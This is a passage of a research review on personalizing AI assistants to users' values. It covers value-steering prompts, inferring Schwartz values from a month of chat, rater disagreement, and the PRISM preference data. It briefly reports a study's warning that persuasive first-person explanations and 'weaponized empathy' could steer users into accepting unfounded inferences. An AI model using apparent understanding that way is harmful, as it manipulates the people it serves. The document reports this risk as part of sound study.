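Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the targeted prompt's advantage over the full profile to selecting the values that matter for the request and contrasting them with less important ones. One of their checks suggests that the contrast is essential. When they removed the list of values to play down, the correlation on Llama fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. (This check used a smaller set of answers, so 0.363 differs slightly from the figure in the table.) Naming only the two most important values seems to have been no better than giving the model all 19. The improvement came when the prompt also listed the values to play down, which makes sense for requests written around a conflict.

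*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that models struggle to find the relevant part of a profile. Models received about 200 statements of a person's values, taken from the World Values Survey, along with four style preferences, and had to choose which of two answers the person would prefer. The best models were right less than 75% of the time with the full profile, and more than 99% of the time with only the relevant statements. The second figure is high partly because the study kept only test cases that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly from the relevant statements. The drop to below 75% still shows that the rest of a profile can distract a model from information it would otherwise use correctly.

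Selection can also help when starting from a list of preferences instead of a questionnaire. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped preferences by the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Suppose a friend likes new experiences, finds parties draining and once mentioned a rooftop mixer. A system that searches by topic might suggest another mixer for Saturday, while someone who recognised that the friend was an introvert would suggest trying something new with one or two people.

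Zhao and colleagues generated 1,200 preferences, each with a question and four possible answers. They gave each model five of a user's preferences on other topics and had it predict the user's choice. When those preferences reflected a mixture of traits, Gemma-3-4B was right 29.25% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When all five reflected the trait behind the question, it was right 63% of the time. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 61.5% to 99.25%. Gemini did no better with 25 mixed preferences than with five, scoring 59.5%.

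These gains overstate what an assistant could achieve, because the researchers chose the matching preferences using a label for the trait behind the question. The correct answer expressed the same trait, so the selected preferences hinted at the answer. Zhao and colleagues also trained a search tool to find matching preferences without labels. Gemma reached 43% with this tool, compared with 30.25% with an ordinary search by meaning. This result is a more realistic estimate of the benefit, although the preferences were still synthetic.

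Zhao and colleagues started from individual preferences, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh started from PVQ scores. Both got better results by giving the model less but more relevant information. The advantage of the targeted prompt therefore supports selecting relevant information, but does not favour questionnaires over other sources.

### Uneven results across values

The answers matched some people's profiles better than others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found the weakest matches among people who put self-enhancement first, meaning achievement or power. Their results for Qwen show the pattern:

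| Person's top value | No personalization | Full profile | Targeted prompt | Adapters + targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Power (dominance) | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Power (resources) | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Universalism (concern) | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The paper suggests that the model's default answers are cautious and considerate, so values of that kind are easier to express. For people who put power first, the table supports a more specific explanation, which is that their answers ended up matching their profile less well because they started further from it. Their default answers ran slightly against their profile, but they gained at least as much from personalization as people who put caring or universal concern first. For achievement, the improvement itself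 was smaller, which matters for someone like Dana, who asks an assistant mainly about her career. But each row covers only eight profiles, so small differences between values are not reliable.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness without using individual profiles. In *VALUEFLOW*, they prompted ten models to support or reject particular values at different strengths. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet barely changed when told to reject benevolence or universalism, while Grok-4 and Gemma 3 changed a great deal. Prompts to support or reject conformity had little effect. When asked for two opposed values at once, the models tended to express one more and the other less. This could be a problem for a rule that always selects two targets, because a person's two highest products can belong to opposing values.

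Steering one value also affects its neighbours. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the methods that best reproduce Schwartz's circle inside a model also behave most consistently, strengthening compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on this effect when they treat two targets as enough. An error in choosing a target would therefore also spread to the values around it.

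Steering against a model's default values may fade as a conversation continues. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) staged ten-turn conversations between one model playing the user and another playing the assistant. Without steering, the assistants favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the researchers steered the assistant towards one value and the simulated user towards its opposite, the assistant's default preference prevailed in 39 of 48 combinations of model, method and value. Even when both models were steered towards power, Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary prompt had drifted back towards universalism by the seventh turn. Steering through activations lasted longer, but in some directions it made the model repeat itself endlessly.

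Liscio and colleagues tracked values with a classifier that read the models' activations, and did not check it against human judgement. Real users may also push less consistently than a model told to promote one value. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored only single short answers, and people often discuss a decision like Dana's over many messages, so their results do not show that an assistant would still reflect her profile by the end.

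### How far to trust the ratings

The rank correlations depend on GPT-4o-mini's ability to recognise values in advice. To check this ability, Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate how strongly answers emphasised particular values. Their ratings correlated moderately with the model's, at 0.48. The human readers noticed much less change than the rank correlations might suggest. Their average rating for the targeted values was 4.44 without personalization and 4.62 with the targeted prompt, a rise of 0.19 points before rounding. Ratings of other values stayed almost the same, so the prompt's small effect was mostly limited to the intended values.

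The effect may have been small partly because the ordinary answers already expressed the targeted values quite strongly. The targeted prompt was also the only steering method tested on readers, and it has a weaker effect on Llama than the combined methods. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that people and the rater should agree at least as much when steering is stronger. This is plausible, but the adapters were trained on answers that GPT models had written, labelled and expanded, and a GPT model then scored the results. The adapters may have picked up phrasing that GPT models associate with a value and human readers do not. No human readers rated the values in the adapters' answers, so the highest correlations, 0.522 on Llama and 0.593 on Qwen, depend entirely on the model's ratings.

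People disagree about which values a text expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, collected ratings of 5,211 social media posts from 1,079 people and found little agreement among the raters. An off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with people even less than they agreed with one another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite other work, including *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), in which a model's labels came closer to the human consensus than individual annotators did. Even if that holds for advice, an assistant serves one person at a time, and the consensus may not match that person's reading. Epstein and colleagues got better results by learning from a few of each person's ratings, and a similar step could help an assistant judge which values a request raises for a particular user.

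Ratings also vary between models. When Kim and colleagues had several models score the same texts from strong opposition to strong support for a value, 48% of the ratings changed sign between models. Ranking texts against one another reduced this to 29%. Because Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the same rater throughout, a constant bias would have little effect on their comparison of prompting methods, but it could distort their comparison between values. If GPT-4o-mini underrates how strongly advice supports power, the advice will seem to suit people who value power less well than it does.

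The evaluation can also miss errors in the relevance scores, because the same classifier determines which values the system steers towards and which values count in the evaluation. If it wrongly scores Dana's value of tradition as irrelevant to a promotion in another city, the system will leave tradition out of the advice, and the evaluation will not count the omission as an error.

### A matching answer and a welcome one

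None of these measurements shows that people want advice that matches their profile. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people the 21-item PVQ and showed them advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma involved two competing values, and the researchers assumed that participants favoured the option linked to the value they scored higher on. One chatbot recommended that option and argued from that value. A second recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third argued from the participant's higher-scoring value but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone who puts family first to take a promotion because the extra money will support her children.

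Participants most often chose to consult the chatbot that shared their value but recommended the opposite option. It received 40% of the choices, about eight percentage points more than the chatbot that matched both their value and their preferred option. Participants may have liked a challenge that started from something they cared about. Park and colleagues may also have misjudged which option participants favoured, since they inferred it from a short questionnaire and a broad value can support either side of a decision. Either way, matching advice more closely to PVQ scores would not reliably make it more welcome.

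The preference also depended on the chatbot's role. When participants considered using the chatbots for new tasks, they shifted towards the one that matched on both the value and the decision. They rejected all three chatbots in 12% of choices when the chatbot would only advise them, but in 38% when it would act on their behalf, so delegation may require a better profile than advice does.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to ask people whether an answer suited them, because such judgements also reflect the answer's style and other qualities. This made their measure less affected by those qualities, but it left out people's own judgements of the answers. An answer that fits a person's values may also persuade them more easily, whether or not it is good advice.

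Their design also could not show whether the questionnaire is a better source than behaviour. They compared it only with demographic information, and they used the PVQ both as the input and as the standard for scoring the output. A profile inferred from Dana's chats would have scored lower wherever it differed from her questionnaire, even if the profile described her accurately. A fair comparison would give the same people advice based on each source and ask them to judge it without knowing the source, both when they read it and after they had acted on it.

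## Values inferred from a month of chat, compared with the questionnaire

An assistant could have a language model read Dana's chats and answer the 57 questions for her. Yun and colleagues tried this with 20 people, who talked to a chatbot named Day for about a month and also completed the PVQ themselves. Both profiles used the same items and six-point scale, so the researchers could compare them answer by answer.

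### A month with Day

Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had instructions to behave like a curious close friend. Participants each held about eight sessions and sent an average of 159 messages about subjects such as exams, jobs, video games and dinner. Day's basic instructions did not mention values, but before each session Gemini 2.5 Pro read the earlier chats and wrote Day a strategy. One version of Gemini's prompt included questions about the person's core motivations, fears and values. These conversations probably revealed more than the self-reviews and emails that Dana brings to her assistant.

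Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered each PVQ item as if it were the participant, using only the chats. It gave a score, a confidence level and an explanation that cited the conversation. It had to score every item, including those on subjects that had never come up.

The researchers recruited the participants, who were 20 to 29 years old, through personal and professional contacts. The participants came from varied cultures, but many were students or starting a career, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that people with traditional or security-minded values may be underrepresented. This sample can show that a certain kind of mistake happens and how people react to it, but it is too small and unusual to show how often the mistake happens among users in general.

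### How closely the answers agreed

The rank correlation between inferred and self-reported values was about 0.58. The model matched the participant's answer exactly on 30.1% of items and came within one point on 63.6%. Two people answering at random would match on 17% and come within one point on 44%.

The model's scores could have correlated positively with people's questionnaire answers without the model learning much from their chats. Most people rate caring for others near the top and power near the bottom, so giving everyone the same typical profile would also produce a positive correlation. A stricter test is to check, for each value separately, whether the model gave higher scores to the people who gave themselves higher scores.

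Quadratic weighted kappa comes close to measuring this. It compares the actual disagreement between two sets of ratings with the disagreement that random pairing would produce:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the paired ratings) / (mean squared difference if the same ratings were paired at random)

As with any kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Because the formula squares the differences, a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

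Suppose four people rate themselves 5, 5, 6 and 6 on an item, and the model rates them 5, 6, 5 and 6. Every rating is within one point, and the mean squared difference is 0.5. Pairing the ratings at random would also give 0.5 on average, so kappa is 0. If the people instead rate themselves 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the model rates them 2, 2, 5 and 5, the mean squared difference is also 0.5, but random pairing would give 6.5 on average, so kappa is 0.92. The model's errors are the same size in both cases, but its ratings distinguish between people only in the second.

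These are some of the results from Yun and colleagues, with Cronbach's alpha for each source:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Alpha, participants | Alpha, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
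| Power (resources) | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Security (societal) | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction (thought) | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Kappa ranged from 0.48 for humility to 0.01 for self-direction of thought, with a median of 0.26 across the 19 values. Kappa and a rank correlation are not directly comparable, partly because kappa also falls when a model scores everybody too low, but the low kappas suggest that much of the 0.58 correlation arises because most people rank the values in a similar order. With only 20 people, the ranking of the values by kappa is unreliable, and the gap between humility and caring could easily be chance.

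A kappa near zero can have different causes. For self-direction of thought, three quarters of the model's answers were within one point, and fewer than 2% were off by more than two. Participants probably all rated this value highly, so there were few differences to detect. An assistant could safely assume that Dana likes to form her own opinions, but it could not tell whether this matters more to her than to other users. For face and societal security, the model was off by more than one point nearly half the time, so an assistant that acted on those scores would often be wrong about the person.

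The model's answers were slightly more consistent than the participants' own, with a median alpha of 0.78 compared with 0.72. The model had the higher alpha on eight values. Yun and colleagues conclude that chat can yield assessments about as consistent as the questionnaire's for roughly half the values. But a model can be consistent without being accurate. If it makes one estimate of how much someone cares about national security and applies it to three similar items, the answers will agree even if the estimate is wrong.

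The opposite happened with wealth, where the model's alpha was negative. The model distinguished between having the power that money brings, being wealthy and showing off wealth. These distinctions make sense in the abstract, but participants tended to endorse or reject all three together.

### Charts and personas

Yun and colleagues also asked the participants to judge the results. In one test, each person saw two charts of the 19 values without knowing that one came from their own PVQ answers and the other from the model's. Fifteen of the 20 chose the questionnaire chart as the better representation. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The test may have favoured the questionnaire a little, because participants could have remembered some of their answers.

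In the other test, four AI personas answered five questions on each participant's behalf. Two questions were the same for everyone, one about wealth and one about community and individual freedom. Each participant had written the other three as questions they would use to vet a new friend. One persona drew on the chats, one on the PVQ scores and one on random values, while the fourth was meant to be the participant's opposite. Participants rated how much each answer was like them from 1 to 6, without knowing its source. The researchers then converted the average ratings into percentages, with 1 as 0% and 6 as 100%.

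The chat persona scored 77% and the PVQ persona 73%, compared with 51% for random values and 35% for opposite values. The chat persona's lead was 0.2 points on the six-point scale. On the question about wealth, the PVQ persona was slightly ahead.

The chat persona could win this test even though the chat-based chart lost the other, because the persona ratings covered more than values. An answer could seem "like me" because of the position it took or how it sounded. The researchers deliberately combined the two because pilot participants had judged both at once. The chat persona could draw on the participant's tone and life story, while the PVQ persona had only 19 numbers. One participant said that references to national parks and her fear of heights made an answer feel personal. Another participant, an extrovert, had asked for her Myers-Briggs personality type, and she rated the chat persona's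 answer 6 out of 6 even though it guessed an introverted type.

Most people preferred the questionnaire when comparing the charts, which contained no anecdotes or turns of phrase. So Dana's chats may be a better source for how she talks and what is going on in her life than for how she ranks her values. An assistant that gets her tone right may seem to understand her values better than it does.

### Mistakes in reading values from conversation

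Some of the model's largest errors came from inferring that participants didn't care about subjects they hadn't discussed. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5. The model rated it 2 for him, with the explanation that he didn't think about this, but the subject had never come up in his chats. Another participant rated caring for nature 6, and the model rated it 2. He had talked about meditation and expected the model to connect that with nature. Only 6.3% of the 2,207 topics that the researchers extracted from the chats concerned culture, which may help explain why the model underrated tradition.

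The study encouraged this mistake by requiring a score for every item. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) met the same problem in *Value Faces*, where a model rated the values people express in messages to friends, family and colleagues. In pilot tests without a "no data" option, models gave artificially low scores to values that nobody had discussed. The final system includes the option and gives more weight to conversations that reveal more about the person. With such an option, Dana's assistant could mark tradition as "no data" and ask her about it.

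More chat would not necessarily fill the gaps, because people show different sides of themselves in different relationships. Koo and colleagues built a separate profile for each relationship from 79 chat histories belonging to 18 people, then used the profiles to predict which relationship other conversations came from. The odds of a correct prediction were twice those of guessing. With four relationships to choose from, that would mean 40% accuracy instead of 25%. The inferred differences also corresponded to those participants had reported before seeing any results. The profiles evidently overlap a lot, but an assistant that knows Dana only from work will still have a partial view of her.

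The model also overinterpreted incidental details. One participant rated the importance of being wealthy 5, but the model rated it 2 for him, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. Another liked to provoke odd reactions from Day, which the model interpreted as a wish for power over people. It rated that value 5 for him, although his own rating was 2.

The model also made the subtler error of confusing shame with concern for public image. The PVQ items for face cover being shamed or humiliated and protecting one's image. The model gave a participant who had described herself in the chats as shy and embarrassed a 6 on the item about never being shamed, with a stated confidence of 95%. She gave herself a 3 and said she did not really care what other people thought. Another participant objected that the model had treated the shame he inflicted on himself as a fear of humiliation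 by others. People can feel ashamed often without prioritizing their reputation, so an emotion that recurs in chat is weak evidence for a value.

Indirect evidence can still lead to a good inference. A third participant rated a secure and stable country 5, and the model gave it the same rating, citing his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. He was struck by how precise the inference was. Newer models may be better at telling this kind of evidence from irrelevant details, but they cannot use evidence that a user has never mentioned.

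### When participants sided with the model

Five participants preferred the model's chart to their own, and some of their reasons point to faults in their questionnaire answers. One had misread several items about leadership. Another, who is Korean, said that people from her country tend to pick middle answers and that she would be more opinionated if she took the questionnaire again. Centring would not have corrected this, because it does not spread out a person's scores. A third found that the model did best on the items where he had thought "it depends".

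Some participants also had trouble with the questionnaire's wording. One wondered whether wanting her country to be "secure and stable" would make her sound like a Republican, and several said that changing one word would have changed their answer.

One participant's response is harder to interpret. He described talking himself into his choice of a PhD, and felt that his chats revealed a wish to be rich that he had not admitted in the questionnaire. This may be a true insight that self-report would have missed. But he was also the participant whose national security score was based only on his not mentioning the subject, and after reading the model's explanation he agreed that he just didn't think about it. Because he accepted a conclusion that had no evidence behind it, his agreement about wealth is weak evidence too.

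Another participant had rated caring for nature 5, but the model gave her a 2. She decided the lower score was reasonable, because she cared about nature but did little for it. Her original answer may still have been correct, since the PVQ measures what is important to a person, not how much she does about it.

The explanations were well suited to changing people's minds because they imitated the participant's own voice, in the first person, and cited things the participant had said. Yun and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, and of "weaponized empathy", in which a company could use apparent understanding to steer people. Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, even though 15 had preferred their own chart.

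Participants chose between the charts before they read the explanations, so the explanations cannot explain why five preferred the model's version. They may have influenced participants' later changes of mind, however. A study could test how much of the agreement was persuasion by writing equally fluent explanations for deliberately wrong scores and counting how many people accepted them. For deployed systems, Yun and colleagues suggest asking users for their own view first and showing them reasons against an inference alongside the reasons for it.

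### Repeatability

A model that reads the same chats twice should produce the same profile. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested this for personality traits in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* They had models read transcripts of interviews with 555 American adults about recent experiences and fill in a ten-item questionnaire for each person. Across three runs, most items had an intraclass correlation between 0.86 and 0.93. This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between runs.

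The models' scores were much more repeatable than accurate. The correlation between their item scores and people's own answers never exceeded 0.27. Most predictions were within one point, but kappa was mostly below 0.10, the same pattern as for self-direction of thought. Correlations were close to zero with 100 tokens of transcript and reached about 0.2 for the best traits with 1,000, but the full interview did no better. The self-reports were also noisy, because the questionnaire had only two items per trait. Still, a developer who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would have approved a system that barely distinguished one person from another.

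*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.38 to 0.58, between a longer questionnaire and conversations that a chatbot held to assess personality. Direct questions may bring out evidence that ordinary talk does not, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

A model may not even give the same ratings when it scores the same material again. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models rate the same call-centre recordings four times on 213 measures, such as emotion and engagement. Only 31 measures met their reliability criteria. The measures covered passing states in short stretches of speech, which are probably harder to score than values over a month of chat.

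Averaging several runs reduces the noise. If a single run has an intraclass correlation of 0.50, averaging four runs raises it to 4 × 0.50 / (1 + 3 × 0.50) = 0.80. This would be practical for a value profile that an assistant updates once a month. But changing the model can increase the noise again. Krzemińska and colleagues found that single-run reliability for their personalization measures averaged 0.98 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.85 with its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

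Rerunning a model on the same text tests only whether the model is consistent. The profiles inferred from Dana's March and April chats should also be similar, unless her values have changed. Researchers could test this by splitting each participant's month of chats in half and comparing the two resulting profiles.

### Disagreement over the values in a text

Part of the difficulty is that readers disagree with each other, as Epstein and colleagues found with social media posts. Two readers' ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of 0.201, compared with 0.165 for a reader and an unadapted GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the model on posts that readers largely agreed about raised its correlation with readers to 0.294, and adding each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334.

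Epstein and colleagues point out that these figures understate the agreement. Most posts express few values, and two readers who each notice a single, different value get a correlation of −0.05. Posts in which neither reader sees any values drop out of the calculation, although the readers agree perfectly about them. The figures are therefore useful for comparing readers with models, but not for comparing with the chat study's 0.58.

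Readers disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post, which suggests that people project their own values onto what they read. Users who check the evidence behind their own profiles may do the same.

Agreement is higher when the task is simpler. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models to choose which of ten values was the main one in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Two annotators chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts (unweighted kappa of 0.58, counting every mismatch equally). The reference labels came from two other language models, and the researchers kept only texts on which those two agreed. Individual annotators matched these labels 78.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% across 20 models.

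In about half of their errors, the models picked a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle, and some errors were mostly in one direction. The models misclassified tradition as conformity in 13.7% of the tradition texts, but conformity as tradition in only 2.3% of the conformity texts. They identified tradition in just 60.5% of the texts labelled with it, though they were usually right when they did identify it.

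If Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same tendency, it could have underrated tradition in the chat study even when participants talked about it, as well as when they didn't. A "no data" option would not correct that error. Dana's score for tradition could come out too low even if she often told her assistant about the family holidays.

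## What PRISM participants said they wanted and what they rewarded

The chat study compared two accounts of 20 people's values. PRISM, a much larger project, compared what people said they wanted from an AI with how they rated its answers. Most of its evidence concerns preferences about answers rather than broad values, but what people say and what they reward can conflict in either case. For example, Dana might write "challenge my assumptions" and then give her highest ratings to answers that agree with her.

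### The PRISM study

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants were born in 75 countries, and the American and British samples roughly matched each country's census, but the group as a whole leaned white, Western and educated.

Participants began with a survey in which they described their values and guiding principles, such as those they would want to teach their children. Honesty, hard work and empathy came up often. They also wrote instructions for how an AI should always behave, and rated the importance of various qualities in an AI's answers on sliders from 0 to 100. These ratings were a quick self-report, not a validated questionnaire like the PVQ.

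Each participant then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something people in their community disagree about. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the top-rated model. Afterwards, participants scored their chosen answer on the same qualities as in the survey and rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice.

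Kirk and colleagues call the ratings "contextual" rather than "revealed" preferences because economists attach specific assumptions to the word "revealed". Rating also doesn't require participants to give anything up, whereas making a choice may.

Chen and colleagues give these averages for the seven qualities that appeared at both stages:

| Quality of the answer | Importance in the survey | Standard deviation | Importance in choosing an answer |
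|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 14.3 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 16.2 | 79.4 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | 16.2 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 25.1 | 72.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 19.8 | 66.0 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 22.2 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values or culture | 54.2 | 26.3 | 67.0 |

Almost everyone wanted helpful, factual and well-written answers, so those sliders do little to distinguish one user from another. People disagreed most about whether an AI should reflect their values, so a developer who plans to personalize by values could start by asking users whether they want that.

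Reflecting the participant's values was also the only quality that people rated as more important after a choice than before. They may have underestimated how much it would matter. But the question asked after the choice let them answer "not applicable", and they did so for this quality in 21% of the conversations on any subject. The average of 67.0 therefore leaves out many cases in which values were irrelevant.

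### Priorities compared with ratings

In the original study, Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the slider ratings in the survey and the scores participants gave after their conversations. They suggested that the topics, the models or the task design might be responsible. Chen and colleagues investigated this using 29,347 rated answers from the 1,396 participants who went on to the conversations. They compared only answers to the same opening message, so a difficult topic or a generous rater could not distort the results.

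Because most people rated nearly everything as important, the researchers used relative priorities. They centred each person's seven slider scores, as researchers do with the PVQ, and divided the result by the standard deviation of her scores. In simplified form, their model of a rating is:

rating = average for the conversation + (β + γ × priority) × quality + other influences

Here β is the number of extra points that people with an average priority for a quality give an answer with one standard deviation more of it. The coefficient γ is how much that number rises when a person's priority is one standard deviation higher. Suppose β is 2 and γ is 1 for factuality. If an answer is one standard deviation more factual, a person whose priority for factuality is one standard deviation above her own average would give it 3 extra points, and a person whose priority is one standard deviation below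 would give it 1. If stated priorities were unrelated to ratings, γ would be zero.

To use this model, the researchers needed a score for each quality of each answer. They tried three kinds of score:

- **Text proxies** come from the wording alone. For factuality, the researchers counted numbers and capitalized words. For safety, they counted phrases that urge caution.
- **Lens composites** combine 12 features of the text, including its length. The researchers weighted each feature by how well it predicted participants' own impressions of a quality.
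- **Others' perceptions** are the average scores that other participants gave to the model that wrote the answer. If they found a model's answers factual, all its answers get a high score for factuality.

With all three kinds of score in the same model, the average γ across the seven qualities was:

| How the researchers measured quality | Average γ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxies | 0.00 | 0.09 |
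| Lens composites | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Others' perceptions | 0.85 | 0.23 |

People's stated priorities were unrelated to their ratings by the first measure, but by the last, people did reward the qualities they had said they cared about. This difference held up when the researchers repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the participants. The lens composites fell between the two, but their estimates were too imprecise to distinguish them from either.

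### Why the measure decides whether a gap appears

A person who prioritizes factuality will favour answers that seem factual to her, but a count of numbers and capitalized words hardly measures that. Chen and colleagues found almost no association between this count and participants' impressions of factuality (0.01 on a standardized scale). Suppose Dana, who prioritizes factuality, asks how much notice she must give her employer. One answer states the rule in a sentence, and another names three statutes and four dates that do not apply to her. If she prefers the first, she has acted on her priority, but she would appear to have ignored it if judged by the count. The result of zero is therefore at least partly due to a poor measure, and it is weak evidence that people do not know what they want.

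Longer answers did seem more factual to participants (0.09), which complicates any judgement about their self-knowledge. Someone who asks for facts and then rewards length may be using length as a sign of information, in which case her statement and her ratings are consistent from her point of view. Length can still mislead her if the longer answer is wrong.

The positive result for others' perceptions also needs checking, because a good model may impress people in every respect. Across AI models, the average correlation between the seven scores was 0.92. To test whether the specific quality mattered, Chen and colleagues mismatched the pairs, combining a person's priority for one quality with the AI models' scores on another. When the statistical model included only this kind of score, the average γ was 0.93 for correct pairs and −0.06 for mismatched ones. A γ of 0.29 remained after they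 removed the AI models' general quality from the scores, so people who cared about a particular quality did favour models that were strong in it.

Others' perceptions also had a statistical advantage, since an average over many people is less noisy than a score for one text, and noise pushes γ towards zero. These scores describe models rather than single answers, so they could help a developer choose a model for a user but could not help an assistant choose between two drafts. The effect is also small. One more standard deviation of length added 5.56 points on average, while a difference of one standard deviation in how highly a participant prioritized a quality changed its reward by only 0.85 points.

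The link was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and good writing (1.43). For reflecting the participant's values, it was 0.17, with a standard error of 0.29. This is unsurprising, because other people can judge whether a model writes well, but their view of whether it reflects their own values is little evidence of whether it reflects the participant's. The text proxy for this quality compared each answer with the participant's description of her values, and the link was no stronger (0.10, standard error 0.20). The proxy measured whether the two texts covered similar topics, which is a poor test of whether an answer respects someone's values. The PRISM data therefore don't show whether people who want an AI to share their values reward it for doing so.

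### General priorities and specific requests

The survey had no slider for length, formatting or refusals, although all three affected the ratings. Length raised ratings by 5.56 points, lists and headings raised them by 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusals or reminders that the speaker is only an AI lowered them by 2.14. The models had instructions to keep answers to about 50 words, so a longer answer often had only an extra sentence or two. People may not prefer more length when an answer is already a page long.

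In written comments after their conversations, 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer or more detailed ones, by the researchers' count. Using only comments from earlier conversations, Chen and colleagues found that each standard deviation towards wanting shorter answers predicted a 0.68-point lower reward for length in a person's later ratings. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably improve this prediction. The researchers' coding rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader would have found, so the result applies mainly to explicit requests.

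On a settings page, asking Dana whether she wants a paragraph or a page might therefore reveal more about her preferences than asking how much she values informative answers. But the comparison was uneven, because a slider for length might have predicted her ratings just as well. The comments were also reactions to answers people had just read, and it is probably easier to notice that an answer is too long than to predict how long the next one should be.

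The reasons people gave for their choices tended to match their impressions of the answers. Someone who said she chose an answer because it was helpful usually also scored it highly for helpfulness (a standardized association of 0.55). The association between the stated reason and the matching text proxy was only 0.01. Participants gave the reasons and the scores together, after choosing, so some of the agreement may come from a wish to be consistent.

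### Real differences that are hard to use

Participants differed in lasting ways. The reward for length, measured in standard deviations of a person's own ratings, averaged 0.23 and had a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. If these rewards are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, all else being equal.

Those participants are hard to identify because six conversations are too few to measure one person's taste, even for something as basic as length. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half, used each half to estimate how much the person rewarded length and other features, and found an average correlation of only 0.02 between the two estimates. Even simulated participants with stable tastes produced correlations almost as low.

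The researchers then tested whether personal information helped to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A general model with no personal information was right 65.8% of the time. Adding other information changed its accuracy as follows:

| Information added | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Comments on length and format in the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
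| Her liking for particular models in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Similarity of the answer to her written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Her sliders, combined with others' perceptions of the models | +0.02 |
| Rewards for text features, learned from her other ratings | −0.02 |
| Similarity of the answer to her written description of her values | −0.03 |
| Her sliders, combined with text features | −0.23 |
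| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible general model | +1.11 |

Among the personal sources, only the comments produced a gain distinguishable from zero, and the researchers did not correct for the number of sources they tried. A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one extra correct prediction in 770. Learning from ratings did clearly better than using stated priorities in only one of six direct comparisons, mainly because the sliders had made the predictions worse.

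For PRISM's short histories, neither asking people nor observing them helped much. The test put people's own writing at a particular disadvantage because it measured only how similar the answers were to that writing. An answer that obeys the instruction "don't lecture me" does not resemble the instruction. A proper test requires a model that reads the instruction and tries to follow it.

### The four models in PRISM-X

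In September 2025, 530 of the original participants returned for PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues had each participant talk to four models side by side, in four conversations. Three conversations covered the same kinds of topic as in 2023, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing.

The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no further training. The second was the same model after training on all participants' pooled 2023 ratings. The third also learned a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each participant. The fourth was an untuned Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

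The personalized training starts from pairs of answers to the same message x, where user u preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂. For each pair, it tries to reduce this loss:

loss(u) = −log σ( β log[p(y₁ | x, u) / p₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[p(y₂ | x, u) / p₀(y₂ | x)] )

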